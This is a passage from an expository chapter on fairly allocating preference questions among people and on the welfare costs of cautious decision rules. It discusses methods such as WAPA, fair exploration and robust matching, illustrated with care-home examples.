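Some people cannot answer questions, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. Others could answer if someone provided an interpreter, pictures or more time. If the system just treats questions to this second group as more burdensome, it will stop asking them, and its estimates of their interests will stay poor. When two people would each gain 1.4 from a question that imposes a burden of 0.5 on one and 2 on the other, the best-estimate rule asks only the first. Making the question easier for the second person to answer would help more than any change to the decision rule.

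A relative or carer may be able to answer instead, but the value of their answer depends on how well they know the person. A reliable answer about Ben's tastes is worth 1.4. If his daughter is right 90% of the time, her answer is worth 0.54. If she is right less than about 84% of the time, one answer from her adds nothing to total welfare.

Pessimistic maximin is even more demanding. If the daughter is right 90% of the time and says that Ben is unusual, there is still a 31% chance that he is usual. Both descriptions remain in the 95% credible set, so the rule picks Hedge, as it would without her answer. Because she might give this answer, asking her does not raise the guarantee above 3. The limit of 6 applies only to answers that settle which description fits Ben.

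When nobody can reliably speak for a person, the system can watch how that person responds to different options, as long as trying them is safe. If it isn't safe, the system has to use one of the rules for deciding without an answer.

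## How should a limited number of questions be divided among people?

A system doesn't have time to ask every question worth asking. Its elicitation budget is the number of questions or human labels it can use to learn what people want. The best way to divide this budget among people depends on whether the goal is low error overall, low error for the person the system has the least information about, or better decisions.

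### Dividing 40 questions

Suppose a care home can ask Ana and Ben 40 questions in total about how much they enjoy music evenings. Ana's answers scatter around her long-run average with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's with a standard deviation of 3. After *n* answers, the error variance of a person's estimated average is σ²/*n*, where σ is that person's standard deviation.

One more answer lowers this variance by about σ²/*n*². The total variance is lowest when one more answer would lower either person's variance by the same amount, which happens when *n* is proportional to σ. Ana then gets 10 questions and Ben gets 30. To minimize the larger variance, the home should instead make σ²/*n* equal for both people, so *n* is proportional to σ². Ana then gets 4 questions and Ben gets 36.

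| Aim | Questions (Ana, Ben) | Ana's variance | Ben's variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total variance | 10, 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Lowest maximum variance | 4, 36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers of questions | 20, 20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The last two totals are equal for any number of people and any noise levels. Dividing the questions so that everyone's interests are estimated equally well therefore gives the same total accuracy as asking everyone the same number of questions.

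Ben needs more questions because his answers are noisy, and Ines needs more because she has given only three scores. A fourth score would lower the variance of her estimate by 33, while a 301st from Tomas would lower the variance of his by 0.004. If the home had 40 new questions to divide between Ines and Tomas, it should ask Ines all 40 under either aim.

A prior can reverse the advice to ask more questions of people whose answers are noisy. Suppose the home's priors for Ana's and Ben's averages are each centered on the population average with a standard deviation of 1, and it can ask only two questions. Asking Ana both lowers the total variance from 2 to 1.33, while asking Ben both lowers it only to 1.82. A noisy answer adds little to the prior, so a system that can ask few questions and minimizes total variance will skip the people whose answers are noisiest. Minimizing the larger of the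 two variances instead gives each person one question.

All of these formulas depend on the noise levels, which the home has to estimate from the same answers. It can ask questions in rounds and update its estimates after each round. Cousins also proposes sampling in rounds for a planner who is comparing groups.

### When the widest interval is the wrong target

Asking a question can improve a decision only if the answer could change it. Suppose the home chooses music or a film for each resident separately. It estimates that music is better by 0.5 for Ana, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 6 for Ben, with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate for Ben is much less certain, but if the errors are normal, there is only a 2% chance that a film is better for him, compared with 31% for Ana. Learning the truth would therefore produce an expected gain of 0.20 for Ana and 0.03 for Ben.

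If Ben's tastes are unusual, though, his interval may be too narrow, and a home that never questions him will not find out.

Another problem is noise that more questions cannot remove. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar et al., 2021) is one of several papers on choosing which groups to sample to help the worst-served group. The simplest rule of this kind always samples the group with the highest error. Suppose a model's error rate for a group is a fixed floor plus 10/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers from that group. The floor is 5% for the first group and 30% for the second, whose members often change their minds.

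| Division of 1,000 answers | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 each | 7% | 32% |
| 38 and 962 (highest error first) | 31% | 31% |

The rule gives almost all the questions to the second group, which lowers that group's error by 1 point and leaves the first group's error 24 points higher. Measuring each group's error above its own floor helps here, as it does with the training methods that minimize the highest loss. With that change, the system divides the questions equally.

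### Welfare-aware preference acquisition

Ding and colleagues, whose welfare function appeared at the start, developed the most complete method for dividing labels among people, called welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA). A language model first predicts, for every person and every pair of responses, the probability that the person prefers the first response. The developer can replace some of these predictions with the person's real choices and must train on predictions for the rest.

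A person's utility measures how accurate their part of the training data is. It equals 1 minus the average squared error, and a purchased label has no error. If the model gives a response a probability of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 if the person prefers that response and 0.49 if not. The developer then maximizes

Σ *w*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

where *U*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility, *w*ᵢ is a weight and ε is a constant, 0.5 in the main experiments. A second parameter, γ, multiplies the weights of a target group whose preferences matter most for the application, such as students who want guided practice from a tutoring system. The target group need not be poorly represented.

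The developer does not know the errors before buying the labels, so WAPA estimates them from the average prediction of three larger models. If the original model predicts *p* and the larger models average *q*, the estimated error is

*s* = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term in the last expression measures disagreement between the models, and the second measures how unpredictable the choice is. With *p* = 0.9, the estimate is 0.57 if *q* = 0.3 and 0.09 if *q* = 0.9.

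Buying a label for a person with *M* comparisons raises the welfare function by approximately

(*s*/*M*) × *w*ᵢ × (*U*ᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1).

WAPA requests the label with the largest gain, updates that person's utility, and repeats. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with a utility of 0.75 is worth about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for someone at 0.85. Setting γ to 2 doubles the value of a label for a target member, which is a larger effect than that of the 10-point difference in utility.

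Ding and colleagues prove that WAPA finds the best combination of labels, which greedy rules like this often miss. Each person's labels come in order of estimated error, and each purchase raises that person's utility, so each label's gain is no larger than that of the person's previous label. The gain also does not depend on what the developer buys for anyone else. Taking the largest available gain each time therefore gives the largest total gain. The proof holds the models' predictions fixed and concerns estimated welfare, so labels can still go to the wrong people if the predictions are bad.

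### What WAPA achieved with a fifth of the labels

The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic personas, with a random tenth of each collection as the target group. The table shows average utility for the 77 African personas after 20% of the comparisons were labeled.

| Method | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random choice | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
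| Largest disagreement between reference models | 87.4% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| WAPA, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Best average if all labels were known | 96.8% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

Randomly chosen labels removed about a fifth of the error, as expected, while WAPA removed nearly half. Across four collections and both settings, WAPA beat the best competing method by 2.9–3.2 percentage points for everyone, 3.2–4.6 for the lowest tenth and 1.9–3.6 for the target group.

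The parameter meant to protect badly represented people had little effect. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth's utility by only 0.1–0.3 points. One likely reason is that the personas started with similar utilities, so at the starting values in the table, someone in the lowest tenth would get only about 25% more weight than the average person.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 had a much larger effect. At ρ = 1, it raised the target group's utility by 9–10 points but lowered average utility and the utility of the lowest tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 then recovered 1.2–1.5 points for the lowest tenth, because target members' labels became less valuable as their utility rose.

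Ding and colleagues also tried targeting the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated utility at the start. Compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, setting γ = 2 and ρ = −5 raised that group's utility by 3.3–3.8 points. But the utility of the lowest tenth at the end, who could be different personas, fell by 0.2–0.6 points.

### Do the gains survive training?

To test whether better training data produced a better model, Ding and colleagues used DPO to train a small model on each set of labels, then tested its predictions on new comparisons. For the African personas, average utility was 83.4% after training on predicted labels alone, 84.8% with WAPA's mixture and 85.0% with all the true labels. For the lowest tenth, the figures were 78.4%, 81.2% and 81.8%.

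Across four collections, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average improvement available from true labels, compared with 50–59% for the next best method. WAPA did about as well for personas that had supplied no labels.

However, the choice of γ and ρ made little difference after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied both, no measure changed by more than 0.13 percentage points across four settings. At ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight lowered its utility by 0.1 points, despite the extra labels. WAPA seems to help mainly by finding comparisons that the model predicts badly, and much less by choosing which people to favor.

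The share recovered also depends on the model. With a larger Llama model, WAPA still beat the other methods but recovered only 28–33% of the average improvement on the two collections tested.

In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked free-form responses from four trained models. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, close to 2.31 for training on all the true labels and better than 2.75 for random labels. The raters judged whether a response suited a persona's description, so the result doesn't show whether the people a model serves would be satisfied.

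### What the experiments leave out

The personas in Roleplay are synthetic, and a language model supplied their "true" preferences. The only test with real respondents used opinion surveys from four US regions. WAPA outperformed the best competing method in that test by about 3.5 points on average with equal weights and ρ = 1, but the test did not include training a model.

WAPA's score is also higher for unpredictable labels. If the original and reference models all correctly give a probability of 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25. Buying the label removes this error from the dataset, but the developer learns little about the person's other choices. When Ding and colleagues used only the disagreement term, average utility in the purchased data changed by at most 0.07 points, so most of the average gain does not come from buying unpredictable labels.

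A more serious problem for unusual people is that WAPA can detect mistakes only where the models disagree or are unsure. Suppose every model gives one response a 0.9 probability of being preferred, but the person prefers the other. The true error is 0.81 and the estimated error is 0.09, so WAPA will probably not ask about that comparison. Someone whose preferences all the models confidently get wrong will therefore appear well represented.

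Every persona in a collection also has the same number of comparisons, so the experiments provide better evidence about people whom a model predicts badly than about newcomers like Ines, who have given very few answers.

### Asking some people and inferring the rest

A system with too few questions to ask everyone can use some people's answers to predict other people's. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, choose both the question and the respondents in each round:

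1. A language model estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about everyone's answers to a set of target questions. The system picks the best one.
2. A second model, a neural network that links people to their demographic traits and past answers, sorts them into clusters. The system asks the person at the center of each cluster.
3. The second model fills in everyone else's answer, and the system uses the real and predicted answers to choose the next question.

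The method was trained on survey respondents from the US South and tested on respondents from the West. On a national election survey, with 10% of people answering each round, it was in relative terms 17% more accurate than the best alternative after one round and 13% more accurate after four. Having a language model fill in each person's answers separately did not reliably help, so the links between people seem to matter.

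The method helps less with people who differ from those around them. The next table shows accuracy on the target questions after four rounds. Real answers improve accuracy most for the people whose answers are hardest to infer.

| People asked each round | Everyone | Hardest tenth | Hardest twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| 30% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

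Asking more people raised accuracy by only 2 points overall but by 24 points for the hardest twentieth. Ding and colleagues' definition of this group exaggerates the contrast, because it selects the people who gain most from real answers. Still, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that asking 10% was enough.

They interpret the gains for hard-to-infer people as evidence that the method directs questions to those people. But a cluster's center is its most typical member, so someone unlike the rest of their cluster may wait a long time to be asked. The system also adds predicted answers to that person's history as if the person had given them. Like shrinkage, this makes an unusual person look ordinary, and it can make the system too confident.

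### One question each, or two?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that a person's welfare from an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, as in the earlier example of music and company. They prove that in a large population, asking each person to compare two options just once is enough to estimate the population's average weights, and therefore to find the option with the highest total welfare. But one comparison per person is not enough to determine how unequally people would fare.

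For example, in one care home, half the residents like both music and company, and half dislike both. In another, half like music but dislike company, and half feel the reverse. Each feature is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who dislikes it.

In both homes, every resident is matched by another with exactly opposite preferences. Any single comparison therefore splits 50/50, so asking each resident one question can't distinguish the homes, however many residents answer. A concert in the lounge, which offers both music and company, has an average value of 0 in both homes, but it gives each resident either 2 or −2 in the first home and 0 in the second.

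A planner can tell the two homes apart by asking each resident two questions, one about music and one about company, because the two answers always agree in the first home and always disagree in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison per person that also records whether the preference is strong. The planner can then subtract a penalty for the spread of welfare or choose several options that suit different people.

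This appears to conflict with Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous choices do not reveal average reward, but Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. That rules out cases where a minority cares much more than the majority. They also assume that the system can construct a comparison for any combination of features.

The result gives a developer with a fixed budget a reason to ask half as many people two questions each and record which answers came from the same person. This would reveal that a minority exists and what it wants, but not whether Ines belongs to it.

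### Questions for people who object

Sometimes a system only needs to know whether people can accept a proposal, not what they want in detail. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery over options that gives each person at least their own minimum expected welfare. People answer only yes or no to proposed lotteries.

| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Welfare from the lottery |
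|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

At least one person rejects each option by itself, but all three accept a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

The system questions someone closely only after that person rejects a proposal. Suppose it starts with option 2. The third person objects, so the system tries different mixtures of options 2 and 3 and finds that this person needs at least a 12.5% chance of option 3. It then proposes the mixture with that minimum chance. The first person objects, and the system learns that person's requirements too. If the next proposal is the lottery in the table, everyone accepts, and the second person has answered only a few yes-or-no questions.

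In the worst case, the system still has to learn everyone's requirements. With many people and few options, a version that samples people at random needs to learn only a small fraction of those requirements on average. Choo and colleagues also prove that when people far outnumber options, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of people, because anyone left unasked might object.

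The method doesn't compare one person's welfare with another's, so it avoids a problem that affects every maximin rule across people. But it requires consistent answers, and its guarantee holds only before the lottery is drawn. The third person accepts the lottery knowing that it has an 85% chance of producing an option worth 0.2.

### Who should bear the cost of experiments?

When people cannot answer questions, a system may have to learn by trying options on them, and some of those trials will go badly. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, ask how groups should share this burden, which they measure by each group's total regret over time.

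In the simplest example, two groups can both use an untested option, and each also has a known option. Suppose the untested option is worth 3, while group A's known option is worth 5 and group B's is worth 9. Each trial of the untested option therefore loses A 2 and B 6. Larger differences are easier to detect, so suppose A would need 36 trials on its own and B would need 4. If they share results, 36 trials are enough for both.

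| Plan | Trials (A, B) | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 36, 4 | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Lowest total cost | 36, 0 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Nash bargaining | 34, 2 | 68 | 12 | 80 |

Total loss is lowest when every trial is run on A, because A has less to lose. A then gains nothing from sharing, while B avoids all of its loss. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves some group with no gain. They note that such policies exploit the most disadvantaged groups where possible.

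Their alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. In this example, A gains 4 and B gains 12. A still does most of the work, but both groups benefit, and the total cost rises only from 72 to 80.

Baek and Farias prove that as the number of groups grows, the fraction of the total savings this solution keeps falls no faster than one over the square root of that number. They also tested the solution on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. Compared with minimizing total regret, the solution balanced the benefits across races and age groups and increased total regret only slightly.

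### Fairness to the people who answer

In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding and colleagues mention the burden on respondents, privacy, and people who abandon a survey or never take part. But their method, like WAPA, limits the number of questions without considering the burden on each person.

Some people may have to answer far more questions than others. In WAPA's test on African personas, a 20% budget allowed 9,424 labels, or about 122 per persona. At ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight gave it over a third of the budget, which is about 450 questions for each of its seven members and at most 90 for everyone else. These personas were synthetic, and few real people would answer 450 questions so that a model could serve them better.

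A limit on questions per person can prevent this with only a small increase in total variance. If the home asks Ana and Ben at most 25 questions each, Ana gets 15 and Ben gets 25, which is 5 fewer than he would get without the limit. The total variance rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

Nonresponse raises the burden further. If Ben answers only half of what he is asked, minimizing total variance means asking him about 32 questions instead of 30. He then gives about 16 answers, so the variance of his estimate is 0.56 instead of 0.30.

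People who decline may also differ from those who answer. Suppose 60 of 100 newcomers respond, with an average of 70, and the other 40 would have averaged 50. The true average is 62, so the respondents' average is 8 points too high, and asking them more questions won't correct it. Filling in the missing answers from similar respondents repeats the mistake if people declined because they were unhappy. It also raises a privacy problem, because the system may infer something a person refused to reveal.

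## What do cautious rules cost overall welfare and the people who are well known?

Some people's interests remain poorly estimated however well a system chooses its questions, and protecting these people with a cautious rule usually lowers expected welfare. The price of robustness is the expected total under the best-estimate rule minus the expected total under the cautious option. For Ana and Ben, Standard has an expected total of 15.4 and Hedge has 9, so the price of robustness for Hedge is 6.4.

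Ana's share of this expected loss is 2, because her welfare falls from 8 to 6. Ben's share is the other 4.4, because he has an 80% chance of losing 6 (if his tastes are usual) and a 20% chance of gaining 2 (if they are unusual). More than two-thirds of the expected loss therefore falls on Ben, the person Hedge is supposed to protect.

Engineers often measure the loss from caution in a single "nominal" scenario, the one around which they vary their assumptions. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses this definition and credits it to Bertsimas and Sim. If usual tastes are the nominal scenario, the loss from choosing Hedge is 8, because this definition leaves out the 20% chance that Ben benefits.

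### Who pays for caution?

The table breaks down the welfare loss from caution by person for Hedge and for three examples from earlier sections. In the last row, Ben's welfare from *x* units is 0.5√*x* or 2.5√*x* with equal probability.

| Cautious choice | Expected change for Ana | Expected change for Ben | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge instead of Standard | −2 | −4.4 | 6.4 |
| Concert ticket to Ana instead of Ben | +6 | −7 | 1 |
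| Two units of help to Ben instead of Ana | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 units to Ben instead of 6.92 | −0.34 | +0.30 | 0.04 |

Ben loses when the system gives up the option that would probably suit him best, or when an uncertainty penalty leads it to give a benefit to someone else. Ana loses when the system moves resources to Ben because he might be badly off. In that case total welfare may barely fall even though Ana loses a lot, so a developer who looks only at total welfare would miss the transfer.

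People whose interests are well known also lose more together when many of them share one decision with a poorly known person. If Ben shares the evening with 20 people like Ana, Hedge lowers total welfare by 44.4, and those 20 people bear 40 of that loss. Pessimistic maximin still picks Hedge, because its choice doesn't depend on how many people lose.

### Matching reviewers to papers

Lobo, Payan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, measured these costs on data from three years of an AI conference. The task was to assign reviewers to papers. Reviewers had bid on some papers, and a model predicted their missing bids. A paper's welfare was higher if its reviewers wanted to review it. Lobo and colleagues sorted the papers into four groups and compared three kinds of rule:

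- The best-estimate rule used the model's predictions directly.
- The worst-case rule used a credible set with a 70% chance of containing the true values.
- The tail-average rule maximized average welfare over the worst 1% of outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

Each rule's objective was either the highest total welfare or the highest welfare in the worst-off group. The table shows estimated welfare as a percentage of the best result from any of the six versions, with bids simplified to yes or no.

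| Rule and aim | Total: 2015 | 2016 | 2021 | Lowest group: 2015 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best estimate, lowest group | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tail average, total | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Tail average, lowest group | 98 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Worst case, total | 92 | 91 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 69 |
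| Worst case, lowest group | 89 | 76 | 48 | 85 | 66 | 32 |

Tail averages reduced overall welfare by at most 2%. The worst-case rules reduced it much more, and the one that was meant to protect the lowest group lowered that group's estimated welfare to 32% of the best result in 2021. As with Hedge, much of the loss fell on the people the rule was meant to protect.

In return, the worst-case rules offered a guarantee, whereas all the other rules had a worst case of zero in 2015 and 2016. But the plain best-estimate rule did as well as any other in the worst 1% of outcomes that the model predicted, so the worst-case rules were guarding against something extremely unlikely under the model. This is probably because the credible set limits the average prediction error over all possible pairs of reviewer and paper, so in the worst case all the error can fall on the few pairs that an assignment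 uses.

Tail averages have the opposite weakness, because they are only as accurate as the model's probabilities. Lobo and colleagues treated the errors for different pairs as independent. If the errors tend to occur together, the worst 1% of outcomes will be worse than the model predicts.

When Lobo and colleagues used numerical scores for the bids, prioritizing the lowest group reduced total welfare by 9–20% under the best-estimate rule, 8–15% under the tail average, and 25–30% under the worst-case rule. Most of the loss under the tail average therefore came from prioritizing the lowest group, and that rule's caution did not add to it.

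The study's method protects only groups. Lobo and colleagues point out that in a large population, uncertainty leaves some individual with a worst case near zero under every assignment. Applying pessimistic maximin to individuals would therefore rate all assignments about equally.

### How limited data shifts errors between groups

These losses are estimates, and they may fall on different people than the planner expected. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a planner who must use one linear model to make predictions for two groups. The planner chooses how much weight to give each group's errors, then estimates the best model from limited data.

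Suppose a care home must choose one music volume for two groups of residents. The best setting is 0 for one group and 10 for the other, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its best setting. If both groups have equal weight, a setting of 5 minimizes the average loss and gives each group a loss of 25. If an estimation error leads the home to choose 5.5 instead, the losses become 30.25 and 20.25. The average loss rises by only 1%, but the first group's loss rises by 21% and the second group's falls by 19%.

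Fallah and colleagues prove that, in general, the planner's overall loss near the best compromise grows with the square of the estimation error, while each group's loss changes in direct proportion to the error. A small error therefore affects the overall loss much less than it affects either group. In one version of their model, each group has close to a 50% chance of benefiting from the error once the samples are large enough, but the two groups can never both benefit at once.

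Both groups use the same model, so an error caused by one group's small sample affects everyone, and the group with less data does not necessarily suffer more. If the planner already knows how people's characteristics vary within each group, the average harm is greater for the group whose characteristics vary more. In simulations where both groups varied equally, their errors rose by about the same amount, even though one group had 50 people and the other had 30. When both groups had 30 people but one varied more, that group's errors rose more.

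In the simulations, when the planner gave one group a very high weight, the estimated model also behaved like one with more equal weights, so the favored group got less priority than intended.

### The cost of learning what everyone wants

A system that learns by trying options can also leave well-known people worse off. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study a system that picks two options in each round and observes which one each user prefers. Each user has a favorite option, which they prefer to any other more than half the time. A user's welfare from an option is twice the probability that they prefer it to their favorite, so their favorite scores 1. The system maximizes the product of all users' expected welfare, which is zero if any user's expected welfare is zero.

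To learn how much a user likes an option, the system has to compare it with that user's favorite, which may be worthless to everybody else. Detecting a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons, and each can lose nearly a full round of welfare. Missing the difference loses about ε in every round. Over *T* rounds, the two losses are equal when 1/ε² = ε*T*, which makes each about *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and each loss is about 10,000 rounds' worth of welfare.

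Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that with *K* options, *D* users and *T* rounds, any method's total regret in the hardest cases is at least proportional to *T*^(2/3) × min(*K*, *D*)^(1/3). This bound grows 100-fold when the number of rounds rises from a thousand to a million. They contrast it with ordinary dueling bandits, which serve a single set of preferences. Regret there can be proportional to log *T*, which only doubles over the same range. That comparison exaggerates how much regret fairness adds, because the logarithm applies to a fixed problem, while the lower bound uses problems that get harder as *T* grows. Earlier fair methods that observe users' ratings directly have regret of about √*T*, which grows 32-fold. Much of the extra regret therefore seems to come from relying on comparisons instead of ratings.

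In simulations with ten users and ten options, one of Ahmed and Ghasemi's methods lowered average welfare by a modest 3% and raised the worst-off user's welfare by 50%, compared with maximizing total welfare. The average welfare of the other nine users fell by about 5%. Picking a user at random each round and choosing that user's favorite option raised the lowest welfare by 56% but lowered the average by 12%. Every user gave feedback in every round, so these figures measure the welfare lost to fairness between users whom the system knows equally well.

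### Smaller credible sets

The simplest way to reduce the loss from a cautious rule is to consider fewer possibilities. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends varying the size of the set of possibilities, plotting performance against robustness, and choosing a size from the plot. *Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units* (2015) found that average profit kept falling as the set grew, but that intervals much wider than three standard deviations gave no further protection.

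A medium-sized set does not always give most of the protection for a small loss. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), which is about where to place assets, reports a loss of 2.1% for one set and 10.7% for a set twice as large. It concludes that the smaller set captures most of the benefit, but by its own figures that set improved the worst case by about 4% and the larger one by 18%.

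When there are only a few options, the welfare lost to caution can jump. Suppose maxmin expected utility is applied to whoever ends up worse off. If the probability that Ben has usual tastes ranges from 0.3 to 1, the rule selects Standard and the loss is 0. Widening the range to 0.28–1 switches the choice to Hedge and raises the loss to 6.4.

Another approach is to plan for only a limited number of things going wrong at once. *A Fast Hybrid Primal Heuristic for Multiband Robust Capacitated Network Design* (2014) gives the example of assuming that at most one of two demands will differ from its forecast. Suppose the system chooses for ten pairs like Ana and Ben, and the Bens' tastes are independent. If all ten Bens could be unusual, the lowest total is 90 under both Standard and Hedge. But there is a 97% chance that at most four are unusual, and if the rule assumes this, Standard's lowest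 total is 138. This assumption makes the rule for total welfare less pessimistic, but it does not help the Bens who are unusual.

### Tail averages

A tail average is the mean of the worst few percent of outcomes instead of the single worst one. If outcomes are normally distributed, the average of the worst 5% is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the average of the worst 1% is 2.67 below. In that case, using a tail average is the same as subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the mean.

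Lobo and colleagues give an example with two people who each need one of two items. One assignment satisfies both people with probability 64%, one of them with 32% and neither with 4%. For the other assignment, the figures are 45%, 50% and 5%. They say that averaging over the worst 30% favors the second assignment, but their optimization formula gives 0.26/0.30 = 0.87 for the first and 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 for the second. The first should score higher, since it is more likely to satisfy both people and less likely to satisfy neither.

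The choice for Ana and Ben depends on how much of the tail comes from unusual tastes. Under Standard, whoever is worse off gets 8 if Ben's tastes are usual and 1 if they are unusual. Standard averages 1 over the worst 5% of cases, so a system using that tail picks Hedge, which gives 3. Over the worst half, Standard averages (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 8)/0.5 = 5.2, so a system using that tail picks Standard.

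The result also depends on whether the system averages one person's outcomes or everyone's total. For 1,000 pairs with independent tastes, the average total per pair under Standard is about 15.1 even in the worst 1% of cases, so the rule picks Standard, although about 200 of the 1,000 people in Ben's position still get 1.

### Caps, floors and separate choices

A cap limits how much expected welfare anyone can lose compared with the best-estimate rule. A cap of 1 rules out Hedge, because Ana would lose 2 and Ben 4.4. The system can still use Reverse 21% of the time and Standard otherwise. Ana then loses about 0.2 and Ben loses 1, but if Ben is unusual, his expected welfare rises from 1 to 2.7.

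A floor requires a minimum level of welfare for everyone under every plausible description, and the system then maximizes the expected total. If everyone must actually get at least 3 each evening, Hedge is the only choice. If they must get at least 3 on average, the system can use Standard three evenings in four and Reverse on the fourth. If Ben is unusual, he then averages 3, as he would under Hedge, but the expected total falls by 1.45 per evening instead of 6.4. When the system repeats a decision, taking turns can reduce expected welfare far less than choosing a compromise every time. It also lets the system see how Ben responds to Reverse.

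When people do not have to share one option, personalization keeps caution about one person from reducing everyone else's welfare. If Ana and Ben can attend different events, Ana keeps Standard and loses nothing. A cautious system still chooses Hedge for Ben, so he still loses 4.4, and the system has to learn about him to remove that loss.

The next table compares these methods. Its figures for the cap and the floor are averages over the mix of options.

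| Rule | Choice | Ana | Ben, expected | Ben, if unusual | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Standard | 8 | 7.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Pessimistic maximin, 95% set | Hedge | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Pessimistic maximin, 75% set | Standard | 8 | 7.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 5% | Hedge | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Average over the worst half | Standard | 8 | 7.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody loses more than 1 on average | 79% Standard, 21% Reverse | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
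| Everyone gets at least 3 on average | 75% Standard, 25% Reverse | 7.75 | 6.2 | 3 | 1.45 |
| Separate choices, 95% set | Standard for Ana, Hedge for Ben | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |

Smaller sets and tail averages only move the point at which the system switches between Standard and Hedge. The cap and the floor let the system protect Ben partially, with a much smaller loss of welfare.

Making separate choices for different groups is sometimes illegal. Fallah and colleagues note that, on a common interpretation, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow lenders to use different models for different groups. Methods like PAFO can still improve a shared model for the minority when separate models are not an option.

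### Can people gain by staying unknown?

Cautious rules can also change what people tell the system. Whether Ben gains by withholding information depends on how the system would use it. If the system is choosing an activity, he does better to answer, because he gets 9 if it knows his tastes and 3 under Hedge. He also does better to answer if an uncertainty penalty decides who gets the concert ticket, because being poorly known counts against him.

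The incentive reverses when a system gives more to people who might be badly off. Ben, for example, would lose two units of help by answering honestly.

People can also gain by exaggerating how low their welfare might be. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a welfare of √*x* from *x* units, and there are 10 units to divide. If the system knows this, pessimistic maximin gives them 5 each. If Ben convinces it that his welfare might be only 0.5√*x*, he gets 8. His actual welfare rises from 2.24 to 2.83, while Ana's falls from 2.24 to 1.41.

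Well-known people can do the same. If Ana claims that Hedge would leave her with 0.5, Hedge's guarantee falls from 3 to 0.5. Standard and Reverse then tie with a guarantee of 1, and a system that breaks ties by expected total picks Standard, which gives Ana 8 instead of 6. Maximin is especially vulnerable to such claims because a single very low number can decide the outcome.

It is unclear how often people would behave this way. The studies of matching, prediction and dueling bandits in this section all take people's answers as given. Fallah and colleagues list as an open problem how models affect what people report and what data are available.

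### Should people lose service for keeping their privacy?

A system can discourage silence by assuming that people who do not answer have average welfare. Suppose residents' welfare is spread evenly between 0 and 10, help goes to those with the lowest estimates, and residents can prove how they are doing. If silent residents get an estimate of 5, everyone below 5 gains by speaking up. The remaining silent residents average 7.5, so if the system updates its estimate, everyone below 7.5 also gains by speaking up. This continues until almost nobody is silent.

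The system would then have good information, but only because people had to give up their privacy to avoid losing help. Someone might have to reveal an illness or a family problem, for example. The rule would also penalize people who are unable to answer, since a system usually can't tell them apart from people who choose not to. Pessimistic maximin has the advantage of not pressuring anyone to disclose information.

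A reasonable compromise is to make basic service independent of what people reveal. In the care home, every resident could get a weekly staff visit without answering any questions, and extra visits would go to those with evidence of greater need. That evidence could come from the resident, a relative or a nurse, so nobody would have to give the system a full account of their life. Residents could still share their tastes in music and film without losing staff visits.

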